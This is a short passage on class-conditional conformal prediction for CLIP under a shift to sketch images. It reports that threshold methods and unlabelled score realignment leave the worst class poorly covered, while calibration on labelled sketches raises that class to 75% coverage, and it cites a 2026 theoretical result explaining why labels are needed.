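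Slabs, halfspaces and divergence balls each provide a single higher threshold, which would have raised average coverage but not fixed coverage for the worst classes without making the prediction sets too large. With a 99.9% target, CLIP's sets contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average, and the worst class had only 31% coverage. A method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores restored average coverage to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero.

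Only labelled sketches made a large difference. Calibrating thresholds on sketches of every class raised coverage in the worst class to 75%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. If inputs and outcomes may shift together without restriction, no method can find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new population.
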